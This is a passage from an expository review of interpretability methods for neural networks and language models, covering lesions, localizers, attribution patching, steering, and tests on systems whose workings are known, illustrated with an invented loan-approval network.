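The researchers could find the curve because they knew which quantity to look for and could calculate its value for every token. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) makes the search easier. An ordinary regression predicts a quantity such as a year from the activations. Modell's method also learns which smooth functions of the year the activations predict best, and these functions trace the curve. In Llama 2-7b, it found a curve for the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books.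 Linear decoders could roughly separate the decades along this curve, and steering along it changed the dates the model gave. The analyst still has to supply the quantity, so the method wouldn't find a curve for something nobody had labelled.

### Paths and fixed points

Neuroscientists often record a population of neurons at many moments during a task. The population's activity at each moment is a point in activation space, and joining the points in order gives a trajectory. If the same rule maps the activity at each moment to the activity at the next, neuroscientists can also look for fixed points, which are states that the rule leaves unchanged.

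Suppose the lender adds a unit that reads an applicant's payment record month by month, where 1 stands for a reliable payer and −1 for an unreliable one. In a month without news, the unit replaces its activation x with 1.5x − 0.5x³. The fixed points, which this formula leaves unchanged, are −1, 0 and 1. An activation of 0.2 becomes 0.30, then 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995, so a slightly favourable start settles at 1. A start of −0.2 settles at −1.

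The slope of the rule, 1.5 − 1.5x², shows which fixed points are stable. At 0 it is 1.5, so a small deviation grows by half each month. At 1 and −1 it is zero, so a small deviation almost disappears. The unit therefore works as a memory that corrects small disturbances. In a network with many units, researchers look for states that barely change in one step, then use the Jacobian there to find the directions in which deviations grow, shrink or persist. The network can store a running total along a direction in which they persist.

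In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this approach to compare thousands of recurrent networks, which apply the same rule at every step. One task was to remember three independent yes-or-no signals, and the trained networks had a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible answers. Networks with different architectures differed clearly on similarity measures based on canonical correlation, but their fixed points were arranged in largely the same way. Two networks with a low similarity score can therefore solve a task in the same way.

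Fixed points are much less useful for transformers. Each layer has its own weights, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may change in the next. The weights stay the same from one token to the next, but the activations depend on all earlier tokens, so the current point alone doesn't determine the next one.

Researchers can still follow trajectories both through the layers and along the text. In the logic task, Chun and colleagues found that the capacity for an operation first rose in layers 13–15, when the model began to work on it, and reached the deeper layers just before the answer. Afterwards the middle layers lost it quickly, while the early layers kept it for longer. The two inputs to an operation lay along roughly the same two directions wherever the operation was in the expression. The direction for the answer differed between operations, and between solving an operation and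 recalling its answer. An auditor who trains a decoder at one point in the text therefore has to test it at other points too.

Both the participation ratio and an estimate based on each point's nearest neighbours stayed near 10 throughout the reasoning. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) also found few dimensions in six older models with up to 1.5 billion weights, where the estimates were 1–3% of the number of units. Even so, a two-dimensional plot of a 10-dimensional path leaves out eight dimensions.

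### What a low-dimensional plot can falsely suggest

Groups that overlap on a plot of principal components may be separate in the full activity. On a plot of the first component alone, loan applications a and b both appear at 2, as if the district had no effect on the layer. Adding the second component separates them, and the plot then shows 95% of the variance, but the interaction is still missing. Such plots can hide any weak feature. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the first component of the shifts held at most 15% of the variance, and later components can't hold more than the first, so a three-dimensional plot of those shifts shows less than half of their variance.

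A low-dimensional plot isn't enough to show that activity has stopped or returned to an earlier state. A trajectory that looks still may be moving in a direction the plot leaves out, so it isn't necessarily at a fixed point. Two paths that cross on the plot may also be far apart in the full space, so the analyst should calculate distances there before saying that the network reached the same state twice.

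Random movement can produce a smooth curve in a plot of principal components. If a point takes random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions, its path across the first two components is a smooth arc. The first three components hold about 83% of the variance, and the first six hold about 91%, close to the 95% for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The smooth curve alone would therefore be weak evidence that the model counts characters. The experiments that changed where the model broke lines are much stronger evidence. An analyst who can't run such experiments should at least make the same plot for random walks of the same length and check whether the real curve has the same shape on held-out inputs.

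Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a subspace found with PCA is dedicated to the property used to find it, because many other features may share the subspace. If the auditor plots average activations for different incomes, the axes show the directions in which activations vary with income. To find out what else varies along those axes, she has to project applications that differ in other ways onto them.

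## Testing whether the model uses what was found

The lender's new network carries both income and district, and a decoder can read either one perfectly. To find out which of them the network uses, the auditor has to change the activations and watch the decisions. Suppose the invented network computes

score = 0.5 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2

and approves anyone who scores above zero.

| Application (invented) | Income | District | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Decision | Score with unit 2 at zero | New decision |
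|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | high | A | 2 | 1 | 3 | approve | 1 | approve |
| b | high | B | 2 | −1 | −1 | refuse | 1 | approve |
| c | low | A | −2 | 1 | 1 | approve | −1 | refuse |
| d | low | B | −2 | −1 | −3 | refuse | −1 | refuse |

The network approves both applicants from district A and refuses both from district B, so it decides by district. When the auditor sets unit 2 to zero, the network approves b and refuses c, so it now decides by income. Removing activity to see what changes is called a lesion or an ablation.

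Setting unit 1 to zero instead changes no decision, even though unit 1 accounts for 76% of the layer's variance and unit 2 for only 19%. The network still uses income, but a change of income moves the score by 2 and a change of district moves it by 4, so income determines the decisions for these four applicants only when district is removed. A lesion can fail to reveal a part's contribution when another part outweighs it or does the same job. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as highly redundant, yet liable to lose one specific ability when a few critical components fail.

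### Finding candidate units with a localizer

In a layer with thousands of units, the auditor doesn't know which ones to remove. A functional localizer narrows the choice by comparing how units respond to two kinds of input. Neuroscientists use localizers because a function doesn't occupy exactly the same spot in every brain. To find a person's language network, they scan the person's brain while they read sentences and lists of non-words, then pick the areas that respond more to the sentences.

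AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with 18 language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded the output of every transformer block, and ranked the units by Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are a unit's average activations for the two kinds of input, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs. A unit ranks high if its activation differs between sentences and non-words by much more than it varies within each. A model with 32 blocks of 4,096 units has 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,311 units.

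A localizer's results depend on which stimuli it contrasts. Sentences differ from lists of non-words in both grammar and familiar words, so AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the selected units on scrambled real words, which have no grammar, and on grammatical sentences with made-up content words. The units responded most strongly to ordinary sentences, as the brain's language regions do, and more to natural language than to equations or computer code.

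A good contrast is harder to design for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The standard localizer compares stories in which someone has a false belief with stories in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds describe a mistaken picture of the world, but only the first requires thinking about a mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) also uses pairs of questions about the same story, so differences in the stories' vocabulary can't produce the contrast. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

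The number of inputs also affects how reliably this method selects units. Suppose a unit's average activation differs between two kinds of story by one standard deviation, which is a large difference. Its t-value would be about 11 with 240 stories of each kind, but only about 2.2 with 10 of each. In the smaller sample, about 1% of the units with no real preference would score above 2.55 by chance. If an analyst keeps the top 1% of units, such units could make up much of the selection.

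Even a perfect localizer can select units that don't affect the output, because it selects units by what they respond to. In the loan network, a contrast between high and low incomes selects unit 1, whose activation differs by 4. No other unit differs by that much in any contrast, yet removing unit 1 changes no decision. A localizer that keeps only positive differences can also miss a unit that matters. If the auditor looks for units that are more active for district B, she finds none and misses unit 2, which is less active for that district.

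Attribution patching takes the effect on the output into account. It starts from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, and calculates for each unit

attribution = (original activation − alternative activation) × slope of the output

The slope is how much the output changes per small change in the unit's activation. With a as the original and b as the alternative, unit 2 gets (1 − (−1)) × 2 = 4. Unit 1 gets zero because its activation is the same for both, and unit 3 gets zero because it isn't in the score. The total of 4 is exactly the difference between the two scores. In a deep network, the slope changes as the activation changes, so the calculation is only an approximation and the analyst still has to run the lesion. Han, Andreas and colleagues used this method on 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*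 (2026). One of their minimal pairs is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

### Choosing how much to remove and what to put in its place

The remaining units may compensate for a lesion that is too small, and a lesion that is too large may break the model for reasons unrelated to the function under study. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore removed the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of units in turn. Han and colleagues removed 0.1% in their main experiments and found the same pattern at other thresholds.

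The analyst then has to choose a replacement value. Zero is the simplest, but it may be an extreme value for a unit. Suppose the lender changes the invented network by adding 5 to unit 2 for every applicant and subtracting 10 from the score, which leaves all four decisions the same. Setting unit 2 to zero now gives scores of −9 and −11, so the network refuses everyone, and the auditor might think that unit 2 is necessary for any approval. Setting the unit to its mean, 5, gives the scores in the table above, and the network decides by income.

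The third option is to copy the value from another input. If application b receives a's activation on unit 2, its score rises from −1 to 3 and the network approves it. Swapping unit 2's activations between applicants with the same income but different districts reverses all four decisions. A swap tests what the network does with different information, rather than without the information, as setting the unit to zero or the mean does. This is closer to a refused applicant's likely question of whether someone like her from the other district would have got the loan.

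### Controls, and tasks that should stay intact

Damage almost anywhere can lower a model's performance, so a drop after a lesion is weak evidence on its own. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen units. A single random set may be unusually harmful or harmless to remove, so an analyst needs several sets, and at least 20 for a claim about a single model, as with untrained copies. The random units should also come from the same layers as the selected ones, because damage to an early layer affects everything after it.

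A stricter-looking control removes the units that respond least to the contrast. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used the units with the lowest activation, and Tsvilodub and colleagues used those with the smallest difference in either direction. The second choice is safer because a unit at the bottom of a ranking by t responds strongly to the control inputs, so removing it may do specific damage of its own. Any set of units can also contain one of the few with massive activations, which Sun and colleagues found indispensable, so an analyst should check her lists for them before comparing lesions.

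A lesion study also needs tasks that the lesion should leave intact. After AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 1% of language units from Mistral-7B, the model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". After they removed random units instead, it finished the sentence normally. This shows that the language units are important, but not that they serve only language. Language models receive every task in words, so a model that can't process sentences fails at arithmetic and everything else. Researchers can test people without words, and people with damage confined to the language areas can often still calculate, reason and understand what others think.

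### Double dissociation

Suppose a lesion lowers a model's score on hard mathematics problems but not on simple grammar questions. The removed units might be specialized for mathematics, or the mathematics problems might just be more fragile, so that any damage would affect them first. A second lesion that harms grammar but spares mathematics rules out fragility as the explanation, because mathematics can't be both more and less fragile than grammar. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

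The invented network shows a double dissociation if it also sets the size of each loan, at 10,000 euros plus 2,000 times the value of unit 1. High earners are then offered 14,000 euros and low earners 6,000. Removing unit 2 changes who is approved but leaves the offers the same. Removing unit 1 changes every offer to 10,000 euros but doesn't affect who is approved. The two decisions therefore depend on different units, at least for these four applicants.

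Han and colleagues looked for this pattern in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they removed the most important units and measured the fall in accuracy on every other task, which gave 2,070 combinations. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and social reasoning.

| Units removed | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
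|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each domain's units mattered most for that domain, so the table shows a double dissociation for every pair of domains. Models without their language units made grammatical errors but still mostly reasoned correctly, while models without their physical reasoning units wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

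The average fall was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain figure because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, and so about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. About a third of the formal reasoning pairs also match two tasks of the same type, such as sums in digits and sums in words, which would be expected to share units. The separation of social reasoning from the other domains is based on a much smaller effect.

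Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could make them appear to share computations. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of social and physical words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its units separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. An earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), compared only formal skills, such as grammar, with the functional use of language, which includes reasoning and world knowledge. Han and colleagues report that it found some separation between the two.

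*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) starts from something a model's architecture is known to lack, instead of lesioning the model, and uses clinical data to test what that absence implies about how human abilities are organized. This method needs only one suitable model and enough patient responses. But models differ from people in many other ways, any of which could produce the same failures, whereas a lesion study compares a model with its own undamaged version.

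### Why the lesion studies disagree

Three groups of results seem to conflict. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units that mattered for language in all ten models they lesioned. Jamaa and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, applied the same method to theory of mind and mathematics and found nothing specific to either. Two 2026 studies then reported positive results with other designs.

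| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models lesioned | 10 for each function | 11 language, 5 vision-language | 20 | 6 |
| Inputs for choosing units | 240 + 240 for language, 10 + 10 for theory of mind | 10 + 10 for theory of mind | 100 per condition | Minimal pairs from 46 tasks |
| Units removed | Up to 1% of block outputs | 1% of block outputs | Up to 1% of block outputs | 0.1% of MLP units |
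| Replacement value | Not compared | Zero | Zero | Value from the paired input |
| Comparison | Random units, 3 sets | Random units, 15 sets, and low-activation units | Least selective units | Tasks in other domains |
| Main result | Strong effect for language, mixed for the rest | No larger drop than in controls | Small effect on social reasoning | Large effects within domains |

For language, removing 0.125% of the units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind in only four. Jamaa and colleagues found that removing the selected units did not lower performance significantly more than the controls did on any of six benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the low-activation units did significantly more harm than removing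 the selected ones. Removing the units from the mathematics localizer also impaired theory of mind more than removing those from the theory-of-mind localizer did.

The positive result from Tsvilodub and colleagues is small. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 in their regression (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). This was only 0.06 more than the drop from the control lesion (0.02 to 0.11), so the control caused about three quarters as large a drop. If these figures are in log-odds, as is standard for this kind of regression, 0.06 is about 1.5 percentage points for a model that gets half its answers right. The effect on pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words, was about as large.

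A paired test on 11 models could easily miss a difference of that size, so this result and the negative one may both be right. The number of stories may also help explain why the results differ. The localizer with 240 inputs of each kind worked in every model, the ones with 100 per condition had a small average effect, and the ones with 10 had mixed effects or none. But more stories aren't enough, since only three of Tsvilodub and colleagues' eight localizers clearly or marginally outdid the control.

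The studies also scored the models differently. Jamaa and colleagues had the models write out their answers, whereas the other two localizer studies compared the probabilities of the possible answers. A damaged model may still give the right answer the highest probability but write something unusable. If random lesions cause this too, they will look as harmful as specific ones when written answers are scored.

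The results conflict most in mathematics, because Han and colleagues found their largest effects in formal reasoning. Jamaa and colleagues compared hard additions and subtractions with easy ones. Units that do arithmetic in both conditions cancel out in that comparison, so the units that remain may respond to the difficulty of a problem or the length of its numbers. Attribution patching instead selects units that change the answer. Model size alone can't explain the conflict, since Jamaa and colleagues tested models with up to 90 billion weights.

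Where units are removed may matter as much as how they are selected. A unit in a block's output holds the sum of contributions from many earlier components, and setting it to zero deletes all of them, whereas a unit inside an MLP block makes only one contribution. This could explain why removing language units left the models in one study unable to do anything, while the models in the other could still reason. To separate the effect of location from that of selection, researchers would have to select units in the same models with both methods, remove equal numbers at the same location, and score the answers in the same way. None of the four studies did this.

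The evidence that the theory-of-mind units serve only social reasoning is also weak. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible drop on two language benchmarks, but the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.35, so a drop as large as the one on theory of mind remains possible. The same lesions impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are as they move during a story, about as much as social reasoning. In false-belief stories, someone usually moves an object while another character is away, so the localizer may have found units that track the object.

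### Steering

Steering adds to or shifts a model's activity instead of removing it, as a lesion does. Researchers had already changed models' outputs by adding directions to their activations before *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and turned it into a general programme. The paper links representation engineering to the Hopfieldian view and divides it into reading and control. Reading finds a direction for a concept, usually from the differences between paired recordings, and control changes the activations along that direction.

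Let R be the list of activations and v the concept direction. Zou and colleagues use three operations:

- add or subtract the direction: R′ = R ± v
- amplify what is already there: R′ = R + sign(R · v) × v
- remove it: R′ = R − (R · v / ‖v‖²) × v

The dot product R · v is the sum of the unit-by-unit products, and its sign shows which side of zero the input lies on. In the loan network, the district direction is (0, 2, 0).

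| Operation (invented network) | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Score of d | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 | a, c |
| Add | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | everyone |
| Subtract | −1 | −5 | −3 | −7 | no one |
| Amplify | 7 | −5 | 5 | −7 | a, c |
| Remove | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | a, b |

Removing the direction has the same effect as lesioning unit 2 because only unit 2 carries district. In a real layer, a property is usually spread over many units that also carry other information, so removing a direction does less damage than silencing all of those units.

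A fixed direction pushes every input the same way. Zou and colleagues got stronger effects by running each input with two contrasting prompts and using the difference between the two recordings as that input's direction. They report that making models more honest in this way, without labelled examples, raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the standard test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also warn that a direction that is good for reading a concept may be useless for controlling it, and they have more confidence in a direction that does both.

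Steering can still succeed for the wrong reason. Adding 2 to unit 1 in the loan network raises every score by 1 and changes no decision. Adding 10 raises every score by 5, and the network approves everyone. An auditor who tried only the larger addition would think that income decides who gets a loan. She should try several strengths, compare each with random directions of the same length, and check tasks that the concept shouldn't affect. She should also remove the direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it, then restore it to test whether that is enough to bring the behaviour back.

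Steering can also imitate damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* recorded activations while models processed transcripts of healthy speakers and of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury or disease. It used the difference between the two sets of activations as a steering direction and compared the resulting failures with those caused by lesions. It concluded that breakdowns in language correspond both to specialized circuits and to directions spread across many units.

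### States the model never enters

An intervention can produce a combination of activations that no input would. If the auditor adds the district direction to application b, its activations become (2, 1, −0.5). No applicant has that combination, since a high earner from district A has 0.5 on unit 3. The three units' activations multiply to 1 for every real application and to −1 for this one. If a later part of the network refused anyone with a negative product, that rule would never affect a real applicant, but it would refuse every applicant whose district the auditor changed in this way, so she would be studying behaviour that her intervention had created.

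The problem is most visible with quantities that lie on a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, in a region that doesn't correspond to any day. The natural route follows the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared steering Llama 3.1 8B along a curve with steering it along a straight line. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activations with 50 points in turn, going from one answer to another either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve,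 the most probable day changed in calendar order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured this as the average distance from the answer probabilities to the nearest point on a curve fitted to the model's normal answers.

| Task | Steering along the curve | Steering along a straight line |
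|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the distances were 2.8 times smaller along the curve. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the answers change in a natural way. For the days of the week, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This makes it less likely that the curve is just a by-product of how they plotted the data. A small video model of a car climbing a hill gave similar results. Steering in a straight line between two positions blurred the car and then made it jump, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly uphill.

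Straight-line steering can also produce a false finding about how a model works. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the right mean and spread. They then tried to move the mean of its predictions from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between its average activations for means of 300 and 700. The mean reached 500, but the predictions became far too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the original. The model's predictions also spread out for a while when the numbers in a list switch from a mean of 300 to one of 700, so an analyst could easily mistake the effect of straight-line steering for this natural response.

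Honesty has no ordered scale like those for dates or ages, so an analyst who steers a model toward honesty can't yet fit a curve to the path the activations naturally take and steer along it. She can still compare the steered activations with recorded ones, and lower the steering strength if they lie much farther from the nearest recorded point than recorded points lie from each other.

Copying activations from a real input avoids unnatural states only if the auditor copies the whole layer. Giving b all three of a's activations produces a state that the network does enter, but everything after that layer then works exactly as it does for a, so the approval gives no information about unit 2. Copying unit 2 alone tests that unit but creates an unnatural combination. She can do both and compare the scores. Here both give b a score of 3, so the mismatch with unit 3 can't have changed the decision.

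## Checking the methods on systems whose workings are known

Analysts can test an interpretability method by applying it to a system that people already understand and seeing whether it recovers the known answer. They need such tests because there is no known answer for a large language model, so they can't directly check a finding that one of its layers encodes honesty. The invented loan networks provided a small test of this kind, which showed that a single RSA or CKA score can fail to reveal the district even though unit 2 of the second network encodes it exactly.

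A failed test shows how a method can mislead. How far the failure carries over to other systems depends on how closely they resemble the one tested.

### Treating a microprocessor as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the best-known test of this kind on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 transistors that act as its switches, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours, and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

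Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. The part that adds is built from smaller adders, the adders from logic gates, and the gates from transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether someone using the standard methods of neuroscience would arrive at that description.

They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

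| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor is specialized for a game, so it would be naive to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each does a small part of some basic operation, which one game may need while starting up and another may not. Jonas and Kording therefore doubted that the list would hold for other games.

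They also looked for transistors that switched more often at particular levels of screen brightness, as a neuroscientist might with cells in the visual cortex. A few did so strongly, but none of the five they displayed was directly related to the brightness of the pixel. Average activity in parts of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method that tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity found some real connections, but during Pitfall it missed the one from the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, to the other registers.

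Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorization for dimensionality reduction. Like PCA, it summarizes many recordings with a few patterns, but it allows only positive values. They extracted six patterns from recordings of the chip running Space Invaders and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The chip does depend on both signals, but someone who knew only this would not know that it fetches instructions or contains an adder. Jonas and Kording also chose the number of patterns by hand, settling on six because it gave the most interpretable results.

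They suggest that the lesions would have been easier to interpret if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

### Is a processor a fair stand-in?

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some people told him they had had the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of stretching the analogy and attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, calls the article controversial. *A dynamical perspective* accepts the article's lesson and extends it to gene regulation, where biologists also have rich data but often lack a satisfying account of the mechanism.

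The straw-man objection is partly fair. Jonas and Kording say that they tested the naive use of these methods, and a careful lesion study would have included more games and looked for double dissociations. They also accept that neurons are slower and more complex than transistors, work in parallel on a far larger scale, and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs. But they point out that many of the differences between brains and processors should make the chip easier to analyse. It has only one type of transistor and no randomness, and a researcher can record or change anything in the simulation.

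A trained network shares those advantages, but a lesion to it can remove something specific to a task, because its weights are its program. The chip runs whatever program is in memory, so the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the games' code, which Jonas and Kording didn't lesion. The chip is also much more fragile. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games 44% of the time, whereas Mistral-7B could still finish a sentence after losing 1% of its units at random.

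The study didn't test RSA, decoders or steering, so it is weak evidence about most population-level methods. Its warning about lesions still applies to neural networks, where a part can be necessary for a task without being specialized for it.

### An easy feature and a hard one

A network trained on a known task is a closer test. Andrew Lampinen and two colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such networks for *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues worked out what the results mean for neuroscience.

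In the simplest experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The network had to report two features of the list through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one particular entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. After training, the network got both right for every list in a held-out test set.

The researchers then examined the last layer before the outputs, where both features play the same role, each determining one answer. They fitted an encoding model for each feature. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance on held-out inputs, and the hard feature explained about 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. Even the units that carried the hard feature tended to respond more to the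 easy one.

This is representation bias, the tendency of some features to account for far more of the variance than others with the same role in the output. In the first loan network, district accounted for most of the variance but did not affect the decision. Here both features determine an output, but an analyst who ranked them by variance would conclude that one was about ten times as important as the other.

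The bias also distorts RSA. Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each combination of features and compared their activity. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other. In a second comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on several easy features of the same inputs than like each other, even though the networks trained on easy features couldn't do the hard tasks at all.

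This undermines a common kind of noise ceiling, which researchers set by measuring how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If an auditor used retrained copies of a network in place of people, the copies might compute a hard feature in different ways. Then they wouldn't predict that part of each other's activity, and a model could reach the ceiling by matching only the easy features.

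Lampinen and his colleagues found similar biases in transformers and in image networks. Features that were more common in the training data, or that a transformer had to output earlier, also tended to take up more of the variance. Some combinations of architecture, training method and task shifted or even reversed this pattern.

### Why the hard feature takes up so little variance

Part of the cause is the order of learning. The network unsurprisingly learned the easy feature almost immediately, since a linear decoder could read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The feature's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network improved on the hard feature. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

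A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways. Suppose the lender wants to flag an application when either the payslip or the tax return reports a job, but not both. Two hypothetical networks, each with two units, compute this differently.

| Documents that report a job (invented) | Flag? | Network 1: at least one | Network 1: not both | Network 2: payslip only | Network 2: tax return only |
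|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Payslip | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax return | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 flags an application when both of its units are active, and network 2 flags one when either unit is. The two networks always give the same answers, but network 1 has identical activations for the two flagged cases and very different ones for the two unflagged cases, while network 2 does the reverse. The correlation between their RDMs is −1, the lowest possible, and their CKA is only 0.2. In each network, the flag explains a third of the variance, and the rest comes from intermediate steps.

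To allow for these intermediate steps, the researchers gave every combination of the relevant inputs its own label, which makes 16 labels for a feature that depends on four inputs. They then predicted the activations from the labels, which captures anything the network might compute from those inputs alone. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features at once, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. The two causes together explain most of the bias. This correction requires knowing which inputs matter, which an analyst studying a large model usually doesn't know.

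Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem either. The 2024 experiments showed similar distortions with cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance. Giving every direction equal weight would create a new bias, because most directions in the layer have no effect on the two outputs and may contain only noise.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

In the easy-and-hard experiment, a linear decoder can still find the hard feature once someone thinks to look for it. Lampinen and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed in general, using the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it first.

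A toy version uses only ordinary arithmetic and a secret number, say 101. Adding a random multiple of 101 to a small odd number hides a 1, and adding one to a small even number hides a 0. For example, 714 and 415 both hide a 1, because they are 7 and 11 more than multiples of 101. Their sum, 1,129, leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 101, which is even, so it hides a 0. Their product, 296,310, leaves a remainder of 77, so it hides a 1. Addition therefore tests whether exactly one of the hidden values is 1, and multiplication tests whether both are. These two operations are enough to build any calculation on zeros and ones, as long as the sums and products of the small numbers stay below 101.

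Someone who recorded 714 and 415 without knowing the secret number would have no reason to think they stood for the same thing. A system can therefore compute systematically with information that no simple decoder can read. In principle, a decoder can fail no matter how much hidden computation is taking place.

The argument shows what is possible but not how likely it is. Lampinen and colleagues note that calculating with encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and trained networks toward simpler formats.

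### The same function with different activity

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how much a network's activity can vary while its function stays the same. They study networks with two layers of weights that only multiply and add. Let W₁ be the weights into the hidden layer, W₂ the weights out of it, and Q any invertible linear map. Then

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

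The next layer undoes the change, as it could with the rotated loan network. Suppose someone divides unit 2 of the second loan network by 10 and multiplies its weight in the score by 10. Every score stays the same, but district's share of the variance falls from 19% to 0.2%. A lender could make this change without retraining the network.

In some solutions, which Braun and colleagues call task-agnostic, the similarities between inputs depend on arbitrary choices of weights. As an illustration, they built a network that places items in a hierarchy and arranged its activity for those items in the shape of an elephant. In other solutions, called task-specific, the training data completely determine the similarities. These solutions keep either the weights small or both the hidden activity and the outgoing weights small.

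Braun and colleagues then let the weights drift at random without changing what the networks computed. RSA scores that involved a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. How well linear regression predicted one network's activity from another's depended mainly on which kinds of solution the two networks were, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. A decoder trained at the start soon stopped working, so an auditor has to retrain her decoders whenever the lender updates the network.

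The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then altered it until its activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still gave every training image the same label as before.

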